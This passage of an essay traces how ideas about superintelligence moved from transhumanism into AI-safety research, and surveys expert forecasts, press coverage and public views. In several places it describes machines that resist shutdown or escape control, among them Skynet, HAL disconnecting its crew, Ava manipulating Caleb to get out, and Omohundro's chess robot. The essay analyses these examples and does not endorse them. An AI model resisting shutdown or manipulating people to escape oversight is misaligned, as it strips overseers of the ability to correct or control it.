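|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" | A singularity by 2021, or sooner |
| 1998 | More's Extropian principles | More intelligence and "an indefinite lifespan" |
| About 2001 | Yudkowsky's notice to supporters | "To directly implement" the Singularity |
| 2013 | MIRI's announcement | Smarter-than-human intelligence that "benefits society" |
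| 2015 | The Puerto Rico open letter | Research to make AI "robust and beneficial" |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Machine-learning systems that don't cause accidents |
| 2017 | The Asilomar principles | Strict controls on self-improving AI, and superintelligence for everyone's benefit |

The later texts contain no exponential curves, no date for the arrival of superhuman machines, no promise of immortality, and no suggestion that people should merge with computers. Many scientists found these claims embarrassing, and the argument about control didn't depend on them. A machine with the wrong goals would be just as dangerous if it arrived in 2200, or if people never became immortal.

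The ideas of self-improvement and loss of control both appear in Bostrom's book and the Asilomar principles, but *Concrete Problems* deals mostly with failures that could happen without either. The research agenda was new. In 1996 Yudkowsky could offer enthusiasts a date and a sense of urgency, while twenty years later a newcomer could pick one of the paper's five problems, apply for a grant and publish the result.

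The people involved changed less than the documents. In 2015 Bostrom was still paying a cryonics company to freeze his body after his death, in the hope that future technology could revive him or upload his mind. "My background is transhumanism," he told Khatchadourian. Musk, who had paid for the safety grants, helped found Neuralink in 2016 to connect brains to computers. These facts show where the research questions came from, though critics sometimes treat them as evidence that the research is transhumanism in disguise. The questions themselves, such as whether a cleaning robot will switch off its camera, do not depend on anyone's hopes of living forever.

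### Ideas, money and recruits

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call the people who came together around these ideas an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members drew on the study of existential risk, longtermism (the view that the long-term future matters enormously in deciding what to do now) and effective altruism (a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good). Ahmed and colleagues examine four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that community-building and research support each other.

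They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student decides to reduce the risks from AI, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Real careers have followed similar paths. Nate Soares was working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. By his own account in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director, Nate Soares*, he then wrote a dozen papers in about a year, half of them as the main author. He became MIRI's director in 2015. Brundage, who reviewed Bostrom's book as a doctoral student, went on to work at Bostrom's institute and then at OpenAI.

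Funding came through the same networks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two smaller funders in the same circles had given almost $1.6 million between them, so Open Philanthropy had provided about nine-tenths of the combined sum. Ahmed and colleagues also point to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose Future Fund gave large sums to the community's organisations in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt that year.

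A field that recruits, trains and pays people through its own institutions may hear too few objections. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand this culture to judge its claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building an intellectual world outside the universities, researchers escaped some of academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from people with nothing to gain by agreeing, which was deliberately included in *Singularity Hypotheses*.

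But most scientific fields have shared values, favourite journals and a few dominant funders, and funding from cancer charities doesn't make cancer research wrong. Studying how a community works can reveal where its errors are likely to go unnoticed, but it can't replace checking each argument. The funding has also become less concentrated since the years that Ahmed and colleagues emphasise. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum post with no formal review, government funding for the field overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

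## What AI researchers said about superintelligence

For years, most established AI researchers disagreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and they had little to gain by agreeing. Their professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the subject in 2008, six years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel that met at Asilomar in February 2009.

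### The 2008-09 panel

AAAI asked the panel to consider when AI might succeed and what that would mean for society, including the prospect of computers reaching or exceeding "human-level" abilities. AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs* adds that the panel would address "the myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long term. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became prominent critics of worries about superintelligence. Nobody on the list was from the Singularity Institute.

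The interim report, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. It gives no probabilities and hardly any reasons. The closest it comes to a reason is a contrast between the urgent problem biologists faced in 1975 and AI's "relatively graceful" progress, which AI scientists themselves found rather disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the report mentions Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name.

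The panel's suggestions included:

- more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, so that they cause fewer surprises
- work to define "intelligence explosion" and its possible forms, which some members wanted so that people could judge how likely each one was
- telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and turning attention to shorter-term problems
- research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on criminal uses of AI

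The panel was in the awkward position of reassuring the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely while asking other researchers to work out what one would be. But it did not treat the subject as nonsense, and its call to verify the behaviour of complex systems would fit easily into later work on AI safety.

The group that considered loss of control did not need to discuss feelings. They came up only in a separate group on ethics and law, which discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no such feelings.

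### Overpopulation on Mars

Bostrom's book drew sharper dismissals. In March 2015 Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. A few months earlier, Rodney Brooks had called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

Both men assumed that the danger would be malevolence, which Bostrom had not claimed. Ng's comparison also supports a better argument, that people can't do much useful work on a problem so remote that they don't know what form it will take. Whether this is right depends on how far away human-level AI is and how long it would take to make it safe. If human-level AI is fifty years away and making it safe would also take fifty, the work has to start now, though it could wait if it took only ten.

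*Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, a 2014 article on the World Economic Forum's site, predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect, but said that making it safe would probably take several decades of research, as with climate change.

Two official reports in the autumn of 2016 expressed a calmer version of Ng's view. The Stanford-based One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had helped to start, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, with Brooks and Etzioni among its authors. The report found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and predicted no machines with long-term goals of their own in the near future. Because it focused on life in 2030, it did not rule out a threat decades later.

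In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in which it agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, and that the best way to prepare for distant risks was to deal with present ones, such as security and privacy. Someone could accept this judgement about policy at the time and still think that superintelligence would eventually be dangerous.

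### Müller and Bostrom ask four groups

Panel members are hand-picked, so their views may not be typical of the field. Surveys offered a way to find out whether other AI researchers agreed with Ng and Brooks. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a survey that Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013 and first published in short form in 2014. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 (31 per cent) replied.

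In their survey of expert opinion, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom avoided the terms "artificial intelligence" and "singularity", which they thought would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They instead introduced "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They deliberately based this definition on behaviour, so a machine with no experiences would qualify if it could do the work.

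Respondents gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They then estimated the likelihood that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. Finally, they assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

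| Group | Replies | HLMI 50 per cent likely by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | Chance of "extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
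| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

People who had travelled to Oxford to discuss AGI supplied 42 per cent of the replies, and their date of 2040 was also the overall date. Respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, according to the abstract, but the most-cited authors put it at 21 per cent. None of the groups thought superintelligence was likely to follow suddenly from high-level machine intelligence. The median chance they gave of it arriving within two years was 10 per cent overall and no higher than 15 per cent in any group.

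The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer the questionnaire, calling it biased and any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. If many sceptics declined for the same reasons, the results would make the field look more confident than it was. To check, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, and got three answers. All three expected HLMI earlier than the average for their group, but Müller and Bostrom accept that three answers are too few to settle the matter.

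The wording of a survey question may affect the results as much as the sample does. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, organisers asked when machines would simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 people, 41 per cent said never. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4 per cent said HLMI would never become 50 per cent likely. Some of the difference presumably comes from who was surveyed. But "every other aspect of human intelligence" might include creativity or even consciousness, whereas HLMI only requires a machine to do "most human professions".

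### Etzioni's headline

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016, the AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for a long record of significant work. The question quoted Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence ("much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field") and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows, or 41 per cent, replied (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*).

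| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10-25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

That September, MIT Technology Review published Etzioni's article on the results under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. His reasoning comes to this:

1. Of the Fellows who replied, 92.5 per cent think superintelligence is more than 25 years away or will never arrive.
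2. Anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".
3. People don't regard something beyond that horizon as a threat.
4. Therefore, 92.5 per cent of the Fellows who replied don't regard superintelligence as a threat.

Only the first step comes from the survey, and Stuart Russell is a clear counterexample to the third. He is one of the best-known people to warn about superintelligence, yet he had answered "more than 25 years".

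In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published in the same magazine, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. They also noted that Bostrom's book explicitly doesn't depend on a breakthrough being near. Bostrom even thought the experts in his own survey gave too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell wrote that by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They suggested that his headline could just as well have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

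They also argued that the two surveys agree, which is mostly right. Twenty-five years from 2016 is 2041, and the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey didn't think even human-level machines were 50 per cent likely until 2050. Anyone who had read those results should have expected most of Etzioni's respondents to choose "more than 25 years".

However, their evidence that experts were worried is weaker than it sounds. They say that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people, and an outcome that is "on balance bad" may fall far short of extinction. The evidence shows that some leading researchers were worried, which refutes Etzioni's headline but doesn't establish its opposite.

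In a response that the magazine added on 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that the White House report had partly eased his concern about this. He didn't defend the step from "far away" to "not a threat". The article later carried a milder title, which said that AI isn't as much of a threat as readers might think, but by then people were already repeating the original title. *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017), a post on an AI ethics blog, cites it while claiming that most mainstream researchers think the doomsday concerns are unfounded.

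### Asking about the risk directly

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed many more researchers about the danger in May and June 2016, a few months before Etzioni's article. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied.

When presented with Russell's argument about highly advanced AI, 70 per cent of respondents thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. Only 11 per cent said the problem wasn't real. Yet 63 per cent considered work on it less valuable at that time than work on other problems in the field. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to put more emphasis on research to reduce AI's risks, and 12 per cent wanted less. The most common view, which neither of the headlines in MIT Technology Review conveyed, was therefore that the danger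 was real but that AI researchers had more valuable things to work on for now.

Twenty-nine per cent of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably right, 50 per cent thought it was probably wrong, and the rest thought the chances were about even. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that HLMI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and a 20 per cent chance of an extremely good one.

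Grace and colleagues defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Both definitions depend entirely on performance. The combined forecast gave HLMI under the stricter definition a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 45 years, or by 2061.

Some of the respondents instead answered a question about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Machines that beat people at every task could also do every job, so the forecast for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. Instead, it was 122 years, or 2138. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily gave inconsistent answers, but such a large gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording. They may have imagined institutions resisting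 the change, although AI Impacts says they were instructed to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Respondents who named a year for a given probability expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than those who gave a probability for a given year. Forecasts differed far more by where respondents had studied. Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected it in 74.

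Individual experts also disagreed. The blog Slate Star Codex noted that several were almost certain that strong AI would arrive by 2035, while others gave it at most a 20 per cent chance by 2100. It concluded that the experts contradict one another "and quite often themselves".

Respondents expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026 and simple sorting programs in Python by about 2024, but chatbots could do both by early 2023. These two examples show that expertise in machine learning didn't let people predict progress ten years ahead accurately. Because the examples were chosen afterwards, they don't show that the later dates are also too late.

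### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has repeated the survey three times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the latest round, which came out in September 2026.

| Answers collected | People included | Every task: 50 per cent likely by | Every occupation: 50 per cent likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
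| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

For every task, the forecast date changed most between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts admitted that leaving the question about occupations out of its headline forecast biased the result. Anyone who quotes 2042 as "what experts think" also leaves out a similar question in the same survey, which gave a date 56 years later.

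The 2024 round also shows how hard it is to survey the right researchers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, or 10 per cent, and excluded people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, because they now publish less in such venues. The answers date from December 2024 and predate most of the systems that people were debating when the results came out.

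In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which makes it less likely that, say, students or Americans distorted the result. A low response rate doesn't prove bias, but researchers can't compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't, and Dreyfus's refusal was about opinions.

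### The statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that went further than the 2015 open letter. The Center wrote that preventing AI from wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", along with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* (2026) names Yoshua Bengio as a signatory, and Geoffrey Hinton also signed. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind as signatories.

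The sentence doesn't contain the words "superintelligence" or "singularity", and gives no date or probability. Someone who had answered "more than 25 years" in 2016 could sign it without changing their mind. The signatures show that many leading researchers took the risk seriously, but they can't show what share of the field agreed, because people chose whether to sign.

Views also shifted among people who had been on the 2008-09 panel, which had wanted to turn attention towards the short term. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) calls both short-term and long-term concerns critically important. Horvitz and two of his co-authors, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone, had been members of the panel.

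The AAAI convened another panel in 2024. It had 24 members and covered 17 topics, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI (2025) lists Etzioni, Horvitz and at least five others from the earlier panel, as well as Russell, who was not on the earlier one.

### Three meanings of "10 per cent"

In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction, Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). News reports that autumn also repeatedly gave the same figure, 10 per cent, for three different forecasts.

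| Whose estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents (median) | Human extinction, or a loss of power about as permanent and severe | No deadline |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI killing all humans | Within a decade |
| 272 experts on AI risks | More than a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion | Within five years, without more safeguards |

Hinton's forecast is the most alarming because it describes the worst outcome and covers only a decade. He told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to make such an estimate. The last forecast in the table could come true through financial losses alone, without anyone dying. Its source, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defined experts as people with substantial knowledge or experience of AI-related harms, and included policy advisers and governance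 specialists. Such people know more about these harms than a typical machine-learning researcher, but many of them probably chose the subject because they were already worried.

The median estimate of the risk in the AI Impacts survey was 5 per cent in 2023. AI Impacts defends that figure by pointing out that three of the four versions of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and the other gave 10. The figure therefore didn't depend much on the wording, but about a year later the median had doubled to 10 per cent. The increase may mean less than it seems to, because people with no precise number in mind may simply choose a small round one. Answers also varied widely in 2024, when 26 per cent of respondents put the risk at 25 per cent or more and about half put it below 10.

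### Forecasters and dissenters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, regularly polls a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek, these polls are the best attempt so far to forecast AI's effects, partly because the institute checks the answers against what later happens.

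According to Insider.gr, in late spring 2026 the institute also asked the general public about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population. That would be far more than a million deaths but not necessarily extinction, so the answers can't be compared directly with any of the three estimates of 10 per cent. The article concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

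The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what share of its panel would say in 2030 that reality looked most like a scenario of "rapid" progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of the scenario. The two can differ, because a forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the text after a critic noticed the error, as a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* describes.

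A small poll in October 2026 had very different results from AI Impacts' survey. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and 22 per cent said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than people can. About 6 per cent said that superintelligence also exists, and 52 per cent thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

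Yann LeCun agrees that something fundamental is missing. In September 2026 he was still calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. But he expects other methods to get there eventually, so he would not necessarily answer "never" to Etzioni's question. He also thinks engineers can build such machines safely, a separate disagreement with Russell that a survey about dates would not measure.

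That same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic of language models, disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. But in March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The dangers he saw included misinformation and careless companies using unreliable machines, both of which can arise without AGI.

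## How film, the press, companies and governments ran the terms together

The researchers in these surveys usually read a definition before giving a date. Most other people learn about intelligent machines from films, news stories and company announcements, which seldom define their terms. Even someone who followed all of these closely could conclude that AI, conscious robots and the singularity are a single subject.

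### Four films

In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) describes a plot shared by *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. A machine becomes conscious, breaks free of its programming and turns on its makers. Goode traces the rebellion back to Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. The danger in this plot begins when the machine becomes conscious, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require.

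In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. A soldier from the future explains that it "got smart" and decided that all people were a threat. In the 1991 sequel, we learn that Skynet became self-aware, its operators panicked and tried to switch it off, and it fought back. Apart from the self-awareness, this is close to Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off because it couldn't play chess if it were off. But newspapers borrow the killer cyborg rather than the argument about the off switch. Goode notes that journalists use "Skynet" both as shorthand for the threat from AI and to mock people who seem to have taken science fiction too seriously.

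In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an operating system with a woman's voice. She seems to love him back, but she develops so quickly that he can't keep up. Near the end she admits that she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. Then she and the other operating systems leave. The plot is something like an intelligence explosion in which nobody gets hurt. Samantha's feelings grow along with her abilities, so the film never suggests that a machine could have one without the other.

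In *Transcendence* (2014), Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher who tells an audience that some scientists call the coming change the singularity, and that he calls it transcendence. When he is dying, his wife and a friend upload his mind to a computer, and the upload invents treatments that heal people and connect them to his network. One character is therefore a machine mind, an uploaded person and the start of a singularity. This plot makes it hard to distinguish a singularity of machines from one of enhanced humans, as Eden wanted people to do.

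In *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer called Caleb thinks he has come to judge whether a robot named Ava is conscious. Ava persuades him that she cares about him, gets his help to escape and leaves him locked in the building. Her inventor, Nathan, reveals that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to get out, which he thinks would require self-awareness, imagination and empathy as well as manipulation. Searle warned against inferring a mind from a performance in this way. A machine with no inner life might do everything Ava does if its goal were to leave the building.

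| Film | The machine's abilities | Its inner life | The singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* and its first sequel | Superhuman at war | Self-aware in the sequel | A sudden machine takeover |
| *Her* | Far beyond its users | Love and curiosity | Machines improve themselves and leave |
| *Transcendence* | Superhuman at science and engineering | Perhaps a dead man's | Mentioned by name |
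| *Ex Machina* | Outwits two clever men | Left uncertain | Nathan expects it from his next model |

Eden calls the film versions "pulp" singularities and insists they are not scientific hypotheses. He complains that critics attack film plots and think they have refuted the hypotheses. Some critics even attribute those plots to writers who had carefully distanced themselves from them. He makes an exception for *2001* and *Ex Machina*, whose machines he considers subtler and more rational.

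Goode disagrees about *2001*, where he sees the ship's computer, HAL, turn from a harmless assistant into a "murderous psychopath". The plot better supports Eden's reading. HAL kills most of the crew after discovering that they may disconnect him, which he believes would endanger the mission. The killings are a means to an end, although they look like madness to the astronauts. But HAL says he is afraid as the last astronaut shuts him down, so this film also gives its dangerous machine feelings.

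### What Hawking, Musk and Gates said

Scientists also used films to explain their ideas. In spring 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published an article in *The Independent* to coincide with the release of *Transcendence*. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They imagined machines outsmarting financial markets and manipulating human leaders, neither of which requires feelings. But to explain self-improving machines, they cited Good, then used Vinge's term "singularity" and the term Depp's character uses, "transcendence". The newspaper put the film's title in the headline, next to Hawking's name.

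The warnings that followed were mostly more careful than the headlines.

| Who and when | What he said | A headline |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking, December 2014 | "Full artificial intelligence" could end the human race, though the primitive forms so far had been very useful | BBC: artificial intelligence could end mankind |
| Elon Musk, October 2014 | AI is probably the biggest existential threat, and "we are summoning the demon" | *The Washington Post*: the demon |
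| Bill Gates, January 2015 | Machines that do many jobs should be good for people if managed well, but a few decades later "super intelligence" will be a concern | BBC: Gates insists AI is a threat |

The BBC's headline about Hawking left out "full", which he used to separate a future machine from the software that helped him speak. Its headline about Gates left out both "super intelligence" and the decades of delay. Anyone who read only the headlines would have thought that both men feared the AI of the time. Musk, however, came up with the demon image himself. It does not appear in Bostrom's book, which he had recommended two months earlier, when he also called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

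Press illustrations made matters worse. Eden describes a trend for illustrating articles with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face from *The Terminator*, and Tegmark complains on his page of myths about evil-looking robots with weapons. According to Eden, an American think tank called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". He thinks such attacks created a largely false impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject deserved discussion.

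In October 2015 a teacher told Hawking online that his classes on AI always ended in "the Terminator conversation". Hawking replied that the media often misrepresent what people say, and that the real risk is "not malice but competence", which is essentially Bostrom's view. The picture he was trying to correct had by then been circulating for more than a year.

### How alarmist was the press?

Examples of bad headlines don't show how common they were. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied press coverage more systematically in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They searched *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016 for articles that mentioned AI or robots, and paid online workers to rate more than 8,000 paragraphs for optimism or pessimism and mark the hopes and fears each expressed. Their list treated loss of control, the singularity and merging with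 machines as separate subjects.

Coverage of AI rose sharply after 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. But the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. Worries about ethics and jobs also grew, as did hopes for medicine and education.

This is good evidence that the serious press did more than frighten people, but weaker evidence about tabloids, television or the pictures beside the text. Horvitz had also chaired the 2008-09 panel that wanted to calm public fears, so he may have favoured a reassuring result. But online workers made the ratings, and he is unlikely to have wanted the rise in fear about control that they showed.

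For *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain. When asked to explain AI, about a quarter described it as robots, while 42 per cent gave a plausible description. The researchers then presented eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. The hopes included living longer and having an easier life with machines doing the work, and the fears included losing one's job and a robot uprising. Only the stories about a longer life and an easier one caused more excitement than concern.

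The study can't show that films led people to think of robots, because robots also appear in factories and toy shops, and the researchers didn't compare people who watch science fiction with people who don't. The researchers also supplied the eight stories, so the answers show how people react to the idea of an uprising when someone raises it, not how often they worry about one.

### Goode's robots, and a defence of good stories

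Goode studies real events that the media presented much like science fiction. He doesn't count articles, so he can't show how typical his examples are, but he explains why they attracted so much attention. He thinks the most successful stories make people feel that a machine is neither clearly alive nor clearly an object.

Hanson Robotics' humanoid robot Sophia appeared on talk shows, addressed the United Nations and in 2017 received Saudi citizenship, though her legal status was doubtful. Viewers often called her facial expressions creepy. Her designer, David Hanson, had earlier argued that robot makers shouldn't always avoid this effect, so Goode suspects it was intentional. Boston Dynamics instead released videos of robots with their working parts fully exposed. Many viewers felt uncomfortable when staff kicked and shoved the robots to test their balance, even if they didn't believe a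 robot could suffer. Neither company needed a superintelligent or even very capable machine to make people think about machine feelings.

Programs that played Go gave people a different impression, that machines could have abilities their makers couldn't foresee. DeepMind's researchers compared their program's play to human intuition and imagination, and newspapers ran headlines about AI that had "nothing to learn from humans". Goode confuses two of the programs, which makes it harder to judge how independent the machines had become. He says that AlphaZero beat the champion Lee Sedol, but AlphaGo did that in 2016, after training on human games. The headlines he quotes are from 2017 and concern a later version that learned without human games.

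He also calls the coverage of the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, in Arizona in 2018, sensational, and says no driver could have avoided hitting her. American accident investigators later reported findings that fit the alarming coverage better than his account. They found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, that the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

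Despite his criticisms, Goode thinks people need "evocative stories" as well as facts. AI is technical and its future is uncertain, so a purely factual debate may attract hardly anyone. Eden thinks the wrong stories have repeatedly derailed the debate. Both could be right, since a film can get someone interested in AI and also give them a false idea of the danger. *Her* might prompt a useful conversation about outgrowing one's makers. A picture of an armed robot mainly makes people wonder whether robots will hate them, which doesn't help them understand what a system will do to reach its goal.

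### Misinformation about something that doesn't exist

Seth Baum, who runs a think tank on catastrophic risks, wrote the first long study of false claims about superintelligence, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018). He worried that such claims could lead people who might build superintelligence, or those who influence them, to make bad decisions. But nobody can check most claims about how a superintelligent machine would behave, because no such machine exists.

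Claims about what a living person said, or what questions a survey included, are easier to check. Etzioni's headline, for example, was wrong no matter what superintelligence turns out to be like, but people kept citing it after the magazine softened it.

This fits Baum's main conclusion that preventing a false belief from spreading is usually more valuable than correcting it, because corrections often fail to remove the belief. He bases this largely on research on misinformation about global warming. To prevent false claims from spreading, he suggests educating prominent people before they speak, damaging the reputations of those who spread falsehoods, and drawing media attention to constructive disagreements. If a claim has already spread, he recommends explaining why it is wrong, not only saying that it is, and warning people about misleading arguments they are likely to meet.

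The second suggestion is risky because people who disagree about superintelligence tend to regard each other as misinformed. A community could easily punish an honest sceptic for "misinformation" that later proves correct. Baum's approach works best for claims that can be checked against records, such as what Hawking said or how many people answered a questionnaire.

### Is the chatbot conscious?

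Now that people use chatbots, it is harder to blame films for the confusion. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. Two-thirds allowed at least some possibility that it had them, and the rest chose the lowest point on the scale, which meant that it clearly had none. Participants who used ChatGPT more often tended to rate it higher.

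Someone who thinks the chance is only one in a hundred would still agree that there is "at least some possibility." In a survey published in 2025, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 838 Americans and 582 AI researchers to estimate the probability that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates.

| Date | Public (median) | AI researchers (median) |
|---|---|---|
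| 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The typical member of the public therefore didn't believe that chatbots were conscious, but didn't find the idea absurd either. The researchers gave similar answers, so the question shouldn't be dismissed as a popular mistake. But even if a machine had feelings, that wouldn't show that superintelligence had arrived. Colombatto and Fleming's respondents were thinking of a 2023 chatbot that made frequent errors, and many still wondered whether it felt anything.

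### "Superintelligence" as a company's goal

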